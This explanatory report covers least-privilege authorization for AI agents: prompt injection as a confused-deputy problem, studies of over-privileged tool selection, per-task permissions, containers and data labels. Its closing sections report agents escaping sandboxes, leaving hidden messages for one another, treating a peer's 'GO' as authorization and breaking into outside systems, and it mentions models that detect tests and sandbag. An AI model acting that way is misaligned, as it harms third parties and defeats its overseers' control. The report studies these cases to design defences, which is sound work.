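Agents often get all of their user's access because handing over an existing login is easier than creating a narrower one. Companies also can't predict every request an agent will receive, so they grant any access the role might need. The agent's tools may run with the user's full rights too. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The programs that provide the tools, called MCP servers, often run on the user's computer with few or no restrictions.

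This is dangerous because the model's input mixes the user's instructions with content from emails, web pages and files. Someone can plant instructions in that content, and the model may follow them. This is called prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a case of the confused deputy, an intermediary that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Even if the user is trustworthy and has passed a background check, the instructions may come from a stranger who wrote an email.

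### Five places to restrict an agent

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a report from approved records, have another agent review it, and email it to a named customer. Software can restrict the agent at five points.

| Point of restriction | In this example |
|---|---|
| Which tools the model sees | Record search, a text editor and email, but no tool for deleting records |
| Whether this step may use a tool | Email works only after the review |
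| Which arguments it may use | Email goes only to the named customer |
| How much data comes back | The search returns the approved records and nothing else |
| What it may delegate | The reviewing agent can read the draft but can't open the records or send anything |

Removing a tool from the model's list is the simplest of these, but it is crude, because the agent needs email for this task and could also use it to send the records to a competitor. The two uses differ in their arguments, the values the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as an address or a file name. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe ToolFence, a system that checks both what sensitive arguments are and where they came from.

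The amount of data a tool returns matters because the data stays in the model's context until the session ends. Revoking the agent's access to the records doesn't delete what it has already read, just as removing an analyst from a compartment doesn't erase her memory.

Delegation can undo the other restrictions if the agent receiving the task has wider access. Some systems prevent this with credentials that each holder can narrow but not widen before passing them on. Zhou and Zhang point out that the receiving agent may keep working after the original agent's plan has changed, so the system also needs a way to withdraw the receiving agent's authority.

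### How often agents use more authority than they need

A company could instead give an agent every tool and rely on it to use the least powerful one that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, databases and education. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were ordinary, and the other three had broader access or bypassed safeguards.

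In one scenario the agent has to change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool does this through the personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people. A more powerful tool writes directly to the employee database and skips those steps.

The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a service outage, and later calls worked. An agent had five turns. A scenario counted as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try.

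Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model. Errors made it more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged behavior. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Another model's over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged behavior worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little change in its scores on general tests.

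In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). Some rates differed greatly from those in the earlier study. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9% and DeepSeek-v3.2 from 31.8% to 18.6%, while Qwen3.5-397B rose from 33.3% to 38.4%. The two studies ran the models differently and put the tools in different orders, so the earlier finding that six of 11 models exceeded 30% is best treated as approximate. Both studies found over-privileged tool selection in most of the models they tested.

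The second study also labeled every tool description with the tool's type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, to tell the models how powerful each tool was. In other runs, it instructed the models to prefer the least privilege and to retry a failed tool before moving to a stronger one. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most overall.

| Guidance | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished with ordinary tools only |
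|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The early-use column is based on the original measure, which doesn't count a powerful tool call once the agent has tried each ordinary tool once. But every ordinary tool worked on the second call, so the agent never needed a powerful one. The labels mostly made this model try all the ordinary tools first and then use a powerful one anyway. Even with both kinds of guidance, it used more authority than it needed in two scenarios out of five.

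Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rarely used a powerful tool, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. With the instruction, it finished 32.0%. A stalled task is much easier to fix than an unchecked database change, but an agent that stops at every outage isn't very useful.

None of these scenarios contained an attack. *FORTIS* (2026), which also tested agents under ordinary conditions, found that when a narrow tool lacked an optional feature, models treated this as permission to use a more powerful tool that had it. Guidance reduces this behavior, but only withholding the powerful tool rules it out.

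### Permissions computed for each task

Noyan's system decides which credentials an agent needs before the agent starts work.

1. Someone assigns the agent a task in ordinary language.
2. A separate, small language model reads the description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task requires, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The system demands more confidence before granting a risky permission than a safe one.
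3. Software removes any permission that the user's department isn't allowed to have.
4. Fixed rules break up dangerous combinations. For example, a task that can read an uploaded file may not also send requests to the web.
5. The company issues only the credentials that remain.

The agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable the model becomes. But the predictor would grant too many permissions if someone had tampered with the task description.

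To test the system, Noyan used 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. He trained the small model on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. He gave each permission one to three points for risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions held 31 points. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the points. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, which left just under five points for an average task, about half a point of it unnecessary.

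However, 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% figure counts these wrongly removed permissions, and a system that refused everything would score 100%. Noyan's standard for practical use, set before the test, required that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and that average precision be at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten permissions granted were needed. None of the settings he tried met both conditions.

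At the same settings, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model, but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23%. A company therefore has to choose between more interrupted work and agents holding more permissions they don't need. The small model took about 14 minutes to train on one graphics processor.

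The rules against combining certain permissions added nothing once the predictions were in place. Noyan also tested them without the predictions, as a fallback. In three departments they removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the points the department limits allowed, but they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests blocking an agent only when it has used one permission and tries to use the other. This should avoid almost all of these refusals, but he has not tested it.

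The test contained only legitimate tasks, so it measured how much authority an attacker could have misused but not how many attacks the system would stop. It also used an invented company, and real companies have messier tasks and policies.

### Checking each action outside the model

An agent with the right credentials can still misuse them, so a second method checks every tool call. The runtime passes the proposed call to a separate program, which checks the tool, its arguments and sometimes earlier calls against a policy. The program allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. In some designs, an intermediary holds the credentials and makes the approved call, so the agent never has them.

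Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this program should not be the language model, because a model trained to refuse improper requests might do so 99% of the time, and an attacker can look for the requests in the remaining 1%. Ordinary software applies a rule the same way every time, although the rule still has to be right. Some systems use handwritten rules, while others, such as Conseca, derive them from the task and other trusted information.

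The check also has to happen where the action has a clear meaning. For an agent that uses a web browser, the system ceLLMate checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, because a request to post a comment looks different from a request to delete an account. A rule about which parts of the screen the agent may click would be nearly useless.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to MCP servers. Each server comes with a list of the kinds of access it needs, much like the permissions an Android app requests. The user fills in the details, such as which folder the server may read and which web address it may contact. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that blocks all other access. If planted text tells an agent to overwrite the user's code and send it to a stranger's website, the agent can't use a read-only server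 to overwrite the code or a server limited to one approved address to send it.

The specific folders and addresses a server may use matter more than its general list of permissions. Bühler and colleagues had a language model draft permission lists for 296 popular servers. Of these, 83% needed to contact the network and 74% needed to read files, so at least 57% must need both. Those two permissions are enough to send a private file to anyone unless the user limits the folders and addresses.

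In a test on 14 malicious servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped eight, and part of a ninth that combined several attacks. The other five either used only access the user had granted or influenced the model without touching the computer's files or network. AgentBound isn't designed to prevent either. The researchers wrote the access lists for ten of the servers by hand, so the result shows how well the container enforces a good list.

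The AgentBound paper did not measure how often the system blocks legitimate work, but the accuracy of the drafted permission lists gives some idea. The paper's figure of 80.9% comes from asking the developers of 96 servers about the lists. Only 21 gave a clear verdict, and 17 of those accepted the list. Two of the researchers also wrote their own lists for 48 servers. The drafts matched these exactly for 28 servers. Most of the errors in the other 20 were missing permissions, which would stop part of the server working until somebody corrected the list.

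The container added at most about 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a thousandth of a second to each later operation. A user would hardly notice these delays beside the time the model takes to respond.

| Study | Attacks stopped | Legitimate work blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, training models to prefer ordinary tools | None attempted | Not measured | Extra training, with slightly lower scores on most general tests |
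| Parkinson and colleagues, labels and instruction together | None attempted | Completion fell on five of eight models and rose on three | Somebody must label every tool |
| Noyan, permissions for each task | None attempted | 23% of tasks lost a needed permission | About 14 minutes of training |
| Bühler and colleagues, containers for MCP servers | Eight of 14, and part of a ninth | Not measured | Up to about 0.4 seconds at startup |

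### Labels that follow the data

Checking a single call may not reveal where its data came from. An agent may have permission to read a private file and to post on a public page, and each call looks acceptable on its own. Information-flow control labels each piece of data and copies the label to everything the software derives from that data.

CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, take this approach. In both, according to Christodorescu and colleagues, the agent first writes a program that would complete the task, and software can then analyze how data would move through the program. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a customer's file and email the summary to the account manager. Such a system could work as follows.

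1. The model turns the user's request into a short program, before it has seen the file.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and labels the file's contents as private to the company and as coming from an untrusted source.
3. The summary inherits both labels, because the model made it from the file.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks whether the recipient may see private company data and whether untrusted data chose the address.

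A planted instruction in the file to email the summary to someone else may spoil the summary's wording, but it can't add a step to a program that already exists.

The privacy label works like the rules for classified documents. Under the Bell-LaPadula write rule, a program working with Top Secret material can't write to a Secret file, and the label likewise stops data from a private file from going to a public page. The software can also refuse to open a file that is too sensitive for the task, which corresponds to the read rule. The label for untrusted sources follows Biba's rules, which stop unreliable data from changing reliable data. Zhou and Zhang make a similar distinction for agents, in which a document may supply facts for a report but must not gain the power to approve sending the report to anyone.

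Label creep also affects AI agents. If the system puts one label on the model's whole text, a single private file makes everything after it private. Tracking each value separately avoids much of this, but it requires tools whose effects are clear enough to label. When the user wants to publish something private, a person or a trusted program has to remove the label, as with declassification.

### Fixing a failed software build

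In a hypothetical case, a developer keeps code in 50 projects, called repositories, on the website GitHub. She maintains one public repository, contributes to another, and has 48 private ones. She asks an agent to fix a failed build of the public repository she maintains. A build turns a project's code into a working program and usually tests it.

A developer might give an AI agent her usual access token to investigate a failed build. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a common type of token that lets an agent use about 40 GitHub tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the token's owner can access. The agent reads the build log, the code and a public complaint about the failure, in which a stranger has included an instruction to publish the developer's private code. If the agent follows the instruction, GitHub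 allows every step because the token is valid.

Now suppose that software works out permissions for the task instead. GitHub can issue a token that covers only named repositories and permissions and expires after an hour. The agent gets a token for the public repository, with these limits:

- The agent sees tools for reading code and logs, running tests, and proposing a change.
- It can propose a change only after the tests pass.
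- Its proposals can go only to this repository, and only as drafts for the developer to review.
- The log tool returns the failed build's log, not the whole history.
- If it asks another agent to search the documentation, that agent can use the web but gets no GitHub token.

The planted instruction now fails because the token doesn't cover the private repositories. The agent can reach one repository instead of 50, and its attempt to open another is a clear warning sign because fixing this build doesn't require it. It could still propose a harmful change to the public code, so the developer has to review the draft. This review works like two-person control of an administrator, and it fails in the same way if the developer approves the draft without reading it.

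### Authority that has to change during the work

The main objection to narrow permissions is that it's impossible to list at the start everything a useful agent will need. For example, a build may turn out to have failed because of an error in a second repository, which the agent's token doesn't cover. The analyst tracing a smuggling route had the same difficulty with need-to-know. Noyan found that 23% of tasks lost a necessary permission, which suggests that the problem is common even when the task description is clear.

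One response is to let the agent ask its user for permission. This adds delay, and people may stop reading the requests. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, one company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals may have been correct, but a person who nearly always agrees is probably not checking very carefully.

The system can also work out new permissions whenever the task changes. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a software issue and then to summarize it. Clearing the model's text before setting the new permissions is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the text stays, untrusted material in it may influence the new permissions. To deal with this, a system called Progent narrows an agent's permissions automatically but requires approval to widen them.

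Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a middle course they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can get more without asking, up to a limit its owner sets, but each extra permission expires and uses up part of a budget. Software outside the model issues and revokes the credentials.

Some combinations are forbidden at any price. A session can't combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or send data outside. The cost of borrowing rises as a session gets closer to holding all three:

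cost per minute = closeness factor × sum of (access weight × repetition factor)

Reading a repository has a weight of 1, writing to it 3 and administering it 9. The closeness factor is 1.5 if the session has one of the three forbidden elements and 3 if it has two. The repetition factor starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

In the paper's own version of the build example, the session already has untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding the right to change the code brings in a second element and raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute. A careful agent reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for six more at 14 units a minute, a higher rate because this is its second request. It uses 93 units in all, compared with 240 if it had borrowed both kinds of access for 20 minutes at the start.

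The budget also limits an agent that ignores the costs. In the example, it holds 600 units and gains five a minute, so the agent can spend at most 900 in an hour unless the owner adds more. In a session with untrusted input and private data, reading one repository costs at least three units a minute, so the agent can keep access to at most five private repositories for the whole hour.

In a simulation, an agent followed a planted instruction to collect private code. It gained access to eight private repositories, for between 11 and 18 minutes each, before its budget ran out. The rule against combining the three elements stopped it from publishing any of the code. The numbers in the simulation were chosen to illustrate the idea, so the results show how the system would behave but not how well it would work.

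A budget does little to prevent disclosure, because an agent can copy a repository in seconds. The recommended approach is to forbid access whose misuse can't be undone, or to require approval each time. The system also has to control every credential the agent can reach, including those stored inside its tools. The rule about combinations would block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception.

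The October experiment with tool labels tested one part of this proposal. It showed models how much of a budget each tool would use, but didn't enforce the budget. With most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools, so limiting their use will probably depend mostly on enforcement. Researchers still need to measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could finish before its budget ran out.

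## Graded authority for AI systems: where the clearance model fits and fails

Officials designed clearances for people who read documents. An AI agent can also send payments, delete databases and give other programs access, so a graded system for AI has to cover actions as well as information.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles, starting with least privilege, with limits that change as the agent's task changes. Government bodies in Singapore, China and the United States have published similar advice, but no regulator can yet enforce it.

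| Clearance system | Counterpart for an AI agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Tests of the model | Partly, because a model may behave differently under test |
| Classification level | A level for each action, based on harm and whether someone can undo it | Well, but doubts should raise the level |
| Compartment | The data, tools and accounts for one task | Well, unless agents share a service |
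| Need-to-know | Need to act | Well, if the task is clear |
| Reading out | Canceling credentials and ending the running copy | Better than for people, except for what the model learned in training |

Testers can run the same model thousands of times in invented situations, which no investigator can do with a job applicant. But Bengio and colleagues warn that some models can detect a test and may then understate what they can do. Each new version also needs new tests.

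### Levels for actions

Obama's order grades information only by the harm its release would do. It leaves out whether the release could be reversed, because released information can rarely be made secret again. Actions vary more in how reversible they are. A deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, while a payment to a stranger may be impossible to get back.

Software companies already rank actions by power. Parkinson and colleagues point out that GitHub's roles run from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin, and that Amazon's cloud service sorts actions into List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. But these rankings don't account for secrecy, so opening a public web page and opening a list of informants both count as reading. An agent therefore needs separate limits on what it can read and what it can do. For example, an agent that summarizes Top Secret reports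 may need no authority to change anything.

A hypothetical scale for actions might have four levels.

| Level | Harm from a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Example | Rule |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slight | Easily | Drafting a reply | The agent acts alone |
| 2 | Moderate | With some work | Editing a database that has a backup | The agent acts, and a person reviews the log |
| 3 | Serious | Only partly | Sending a file to a customer | A person approves each action |
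| 4 | Exceptionally grave | No | Deleting every backup | No agent has the credential |

The top two levels resemble OpenAI's published advice, as summarized by Bengio and colleagues, to block an agent from some actions entirely and require human authorization for others.

Under the order, an official who can't decide between two classification levels must choose the lower one, because needless secrecy does harm. For actions, the rule should be reversed. If an official can't tell whether an action can be undone, the higher level is safer and usually causes only a delay. But assigning too many actions to high levels would cause the same trouble as overclassification, because people who have to approve routine actions all day stop reading the requests.

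Small actions can also add up. An agent allowed to send $100 without approval could send it 1,000 times. The order lets officials classify a compilation of harmless items, and a scale that grades actions needs a similar rule, such as a daily limit on the total sent.

Some published scales grade the agent's independence instead of the action. Bengio and colleagues recommend tiers of autonomy, with rules for when an agent must pass a decision to a person. The American standards agency NIST has suggested grading trust by where an agent works. These scales help decide how closely to supervise an agent, but they don't replace limits on actions, because a closely supervised agent with administrator's rights could still do great damage between checks.

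### Need to act

For an AI agent, the equivalent of need-to-know is a need to act, which it has when its current task requires a particular action on a particular thing.

An agent can often complete a task in several ways, and each may need different permissions. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an assistant preparing a report can process the records on its own computer or send them to an outside service, which discloses them to another organization. If processing them on its own computer works, the task doesn't require permission to disclose anything, even though the outside service might be quicker. Some experimental systems now take the plan into account. MiniScope, for example, selects the permissions that a proposed plan needs.

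The need can also end before the action takes effect. A manager might withdraw approval for an email that is already waiting to go out. Software should therefore check the need when the agent writes the email and again when the email is sent.

### Limits that work better on software

An agent's task usually arrives as text, whereas an analyst's duties are broader and mostly unwritten. Software can therefore work out the permissions an agent needs for a single task, although Noyan's test showed how often it can get them wrong.

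An AI agent's credentials can also be much narrower than a clearance. Bengio and colleagues recommend credentials that cover only stated actions, expire after a set time, and can't be passed on by the agent, whereas Snowden's colleagues could lend him theirs. Google's cloud service ties credentials to the computing environment where the agent runs, so a stolen copy doesn't work elsewhere.

A company can end a running copy of a model and erase its working text, which it can't do with an analyst's memory. Parkinson and colleagues propose that, until that erasure, software should record every sensitive kind of access the session has had and keep applying the resulting restrictions even after the access expires. Any agents the model delegates work to would inherit the record, and the model couldn't escape it by asking for a new session.

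Stopping an agent doesn't always stop its work. Zhou and Zhang note that other agents it gave tasks to, saved results, and operations waiting to run may all remain after it stops. Bengio and colleagues want whoever controls the environment to be able to reverse an agent's effects as well as halt it. The stop control also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it.

### Models and classified data

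Shutting down a copy of the model erases only what that copy has read since it started. What the model learned in training is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which are the same in every copy. Nobody can find and delete the part of the weights that came from one document. Bengio and colleagues still list reliable "unlearning" as a research problem, so officials can't read a model out of a compartment as they can a person.

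This matters when an agency chooses between letting an AI model search classified documents for a user and training the model on them.

An AI search tool can follow the existing rules fairly closely. The software gives the model only documents that the analyst's account can open, and erases the model's copies when the session ends. The answer can list its sources, so the analyst knows which markings to carry into a new paper.

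But any fault in the account's permissions also carries over to the tool. Teixeira had to find and read intelligence pages himself. With an AI search tool, someone with his access could ask one question and get a summary of hundreds of reports. The effort of searching has probably limited what some insiders took, and AI removes much of that effort. Agencies that introduce such tools therefore have more reason to enforce need-to-know on the network.

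Agencies could also limit total access. A 2004 JASON panel proposed charging for access in tokens, according to Parkinson and colleagues. One token would stand for the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on a screen for a day. If a search tool charged this way for every document it opened, a summary of 500 reports would use 500 tokens, and a user with a monthly allowance of 200 would need a manager's approval. Software can do this accounting, which people might find a nuisance.

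Training is harder to fit into the rules. ADEPT-50, a 1960s computer system, gave each output the highest label of its inputs. By that rule, a model trained on Secret satellite reports and Top Secret intercepts has the label (Top Secret, {SI, TK}), and so does everything it writes. In the hypothetical agency with 20 compartments, a model trained on two of them could serve about five ordinary employees and the ten administrators, while one trained on three could serve only the administrators.

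The agency could train 20 separate models, one for each compartment. That would keep the compartments intact, but no model could connect a warning in one compartment with a warning in another, and making such connections is the main reason to want the tool.

The agency could instead train one model on everything and teach it to refuse improper questions. The model would then be the only barrier between the user and the other 18 compartments. If it wrongly answered one improper question in 100, and each attempt were independent, a user would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts. An insider who copied the weights could keep trying on a private computer, where the agency would have no log.

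### Permissions that combine

An agency can give every AI agent narrow permissions that are still dangerous in combination. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege misses this because it examines one identity at a time. Least privilege can also miss gatekeeping, in which an agent can't open a file but can approve someone else's request to open it.

Parisel starts by measuring how far apart two resources are in an organization:

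distance = sensitivity multiplier × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole organization as 0. The multiplier runs from 1 to 2. Two sensitive resources in the same department are close together, while two that share only the head office are far apart. A mistake or attack can spread further if one agent can act on two distant resources.

The next step is to map which agents may influence which others. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The map links them only if the distance between their actions reaches a threshold that the organization sets. An agent's effective autonomy is everything that it and the agents further along the links can do.

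In Parisel's invented company, one agent can change wire transfers and approve entries in a signing queue. The transfers and the queue both belong to the finance department, so the distance between them is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.05. A second agent reads the queue and can open the list of software due for release, which belongs to engineering. Finance and engineering meet one level higher, so the first agent's effective autonomy spans 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, four times the span of its own permissions. This is below the company's limit of 0.5 for any one agent, so both agents would pass if checked separately. But the method flags the pair because approval in the queue unlocks the release list.

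In another pair from the same example, one agent requests access and supplies the evidence, and the other reads it and decides. The first agent can't approve its own request, but it can influence the one that does. Military special access programs face a similar problem when a member nominates a friend, but there a human official decides and can ask questions.

Parisel's condition for "least autonomy" has three parts:

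- no agent's effective autonomy spans more than the limit;
- the organization has explicitly allowed every link on the map;
- no group of agents combines influence with approval power, or connects areas that are meant to stay separate.

This method is useful for finding combinations that nobody planned, but so far only an invented example supports it. Its distance measure reflects the organization chart more than the harm. A list of informants and a list of their meeting places would count as close together if the same office held both, although the combination could get people killed. Reading a file and deleting it also have no distance between them. The threshold is hard to set too. If it were low and all of a company's agents could message one another, every agent would appear able to do everything, and the map would not help in deciding what to fix first.

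### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to attempt a cybersecurity task in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without reaching the internet or, in most cases, the other agents. But the sandboxes could all use an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service had its own internet connection.

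The agents got around both limits through the shared service, where they left messages for other agents and used flaws to reach the internet. They left the first message on May 12. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know what the messages meant. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had made a new board, and on July 11 they got into Hugging Face. An alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents on July 19.

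Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to share as few mechanisms as possible applies well to this weakness. A map like Parisel's might have shown that many agents could read from and write to the service, but no map of permissions would have shown flaws that nobody knew about.

OpenAI had other limits but did not apply them. It wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran these tests without the instructions, automatic reviewers and classifiers it uses in its public products. It also did not run the monitors that check agents' written reasoning. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT setup reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than 100-fold. It also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when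 it already knew what to look for.

A list of permissions can miss an agent that acts as an approver, as one exchange shows. An agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and it paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and went ahead. OpenAI had given neither agent the power to approve anything. Under Zhou and Zhang's distinction, a message may give an agent information but should not be able to grant authority.

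Some of the agents wrote that the activity was unethical and took no part. METR, an independent research organization, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The account of the two months before that therefore depends mostly on OpenAI.

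### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler failure. The tests were meant to run on a closed network, and the instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But some machines were connected to the internet all along because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the tests.

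Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations in all. The first incident dates from April, and the review began on July 23. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything.

The closed network was the only limit on which systems the models could reach. The instructions didn't say which systems were in scope, and nobody was checking the runs as they happened. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs of that test, the model attacked the real company and obtained several hundred rows of its data. In another test, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

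Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognizing in its written reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it found that the target was real, though it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions that the three situations differed, so they don't show that newer models behave better.

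A need-to-act rule would not have depended on what the models concluded. If software had let them contact only the machines in the exercise, the mistake about the internet connection would not have mattered.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In the third case, on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent "found a way around those blocks". The agent was part of an internal OpenAI evaluation, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ*, and a company spokesman said that its models had done things OpenAI had not planned.

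The blocks that failed were on the Australian government's site. By Albanese's account they were in force, but they did not stop an agent that kept trying. The agent needed only published figures, so a limit on OpenAI's side that let it read only public pages would have suited the task. Such a limit is hard to write for a website that serves public and internal files from the same place.

OpenAI says the agent then saw combined health statistics and internal file names. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Both say there is no evidence that it reached anyone's personal records.

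OpenAI found out in August, while it was looking for other misbehavior by its models, and told the Australian agency through a public mailbox on September 10, 84 days after the event. An agent can do in minutes what took Hanssen years, so if no one notices for weeks, there is plenty of time for harm even if the agent's credentials expire within the hour.

### One model in all 1,000 posts

Suppose the hypothetical agency fills all 1,000 posts with copies of one AI model. It keeps its 20 compartments, gives each ordinary copy access to two, and has ten copies do the administrators' work.

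Planted text in a document can mislead a single copy. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misled, the results are the same as for people. Compartments cut the chance that a given document leaks from 63% to 10%, and one misled ordinary copy can give away only a tenth of the holdings.

All the copies also have the same weights, so they may share a fault. Let c be the chance that a shared fault makes every copy give away what it can reach. If n copies can open a document, the chance that it leaks is:

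1 − (1 − c) × 0.999^n

Without compartments n is 1,000, and with them it is 109.

| Chance of a shared fault | Document leaks, no compartments | Document leaks, 20 compartments | Everything leaks, 20 compartments |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 63.2% | 10.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 63.3% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 63.6% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 66.9% | 19.3% | 10.9% |

The 1% in the first row of the last column comes from the administrators. The shared fault adds almost its full probability to that, and dividing the holdings into more compartments wouldn't help, because each one has a faulty copy working in it. Among 990 human staff without administrator rights, at least ten would have to be disloyal before everything could leak, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

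A small chance of a shared fault hardly changes the average loss, so an agency that looked only at averages could easily overlook it, just as it might overlook the risk from its administrators.

Nobody has a good estimate of c. Espionage cases give a rough idea of how often cleared people betray secrets, but a new model has no such history, and companies replace their models often. If the agency changed models twice a year, and each new model had a 1% chance of a serious shared fault, the chance of getting at least one faulty model in five years would be about 10%.

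A shared fault may not affect every copy. In the Hugging Face attack, about 58% of the agents on the board joined in. That figure has several causes, since the agents had different tasks, came from more than one model, and influenced one another through messages. If a fault makes a share f of the copies give away what they can reach, the chance that a given document leaks is 1 − (1 − f)^109. That is 10% if one copy in 1,000 acts on the fault, 67% if one in 100 does, and more than 99% if one in 20 does. Compartments therefore stop helping long before the fault affects most copies.

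Anthropic's review suggests that failures come in clusters. Six of its 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500, but in four of those the same model made the same mistake in the same test. An agency that treated the six failures as independent would underestimate how often copies of a model fail together in the same situation.

Using two different models would limit the loss only if the agency assigned them to separate compartments. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a shared fault, independently of the other. If one model handles ten compartments and the other handles the remaining ten, a fault in one exposes half the holdings, and the chance that faults expose everything is 1 in 10,000. If both models work in every compartment, a fault in either exposes everything, and that chance rises to about 2%.

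Requiring approval from two different models is better than requiring it from two copies of the same model, because a single fault could make both copies consent, while the different models would both have to be faulty. Their faults may not be independent, though, because developers often train their models on similar data with similar methods. An internal model led the attack at Hugging Face, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's released models, also copied private data.

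Shared weights make a bad model easier to remove. When OpenAI traced the attack to its internal model, it could quarantine the weights and take every copy out of use. But if the agency's only model were faulty, quarantining it would leave all 1,000 posts empty at once. Officials would have to stop all the work or keep using a model they knew they couldn't trust, so the agency would need a second model or enough trained people to take over.
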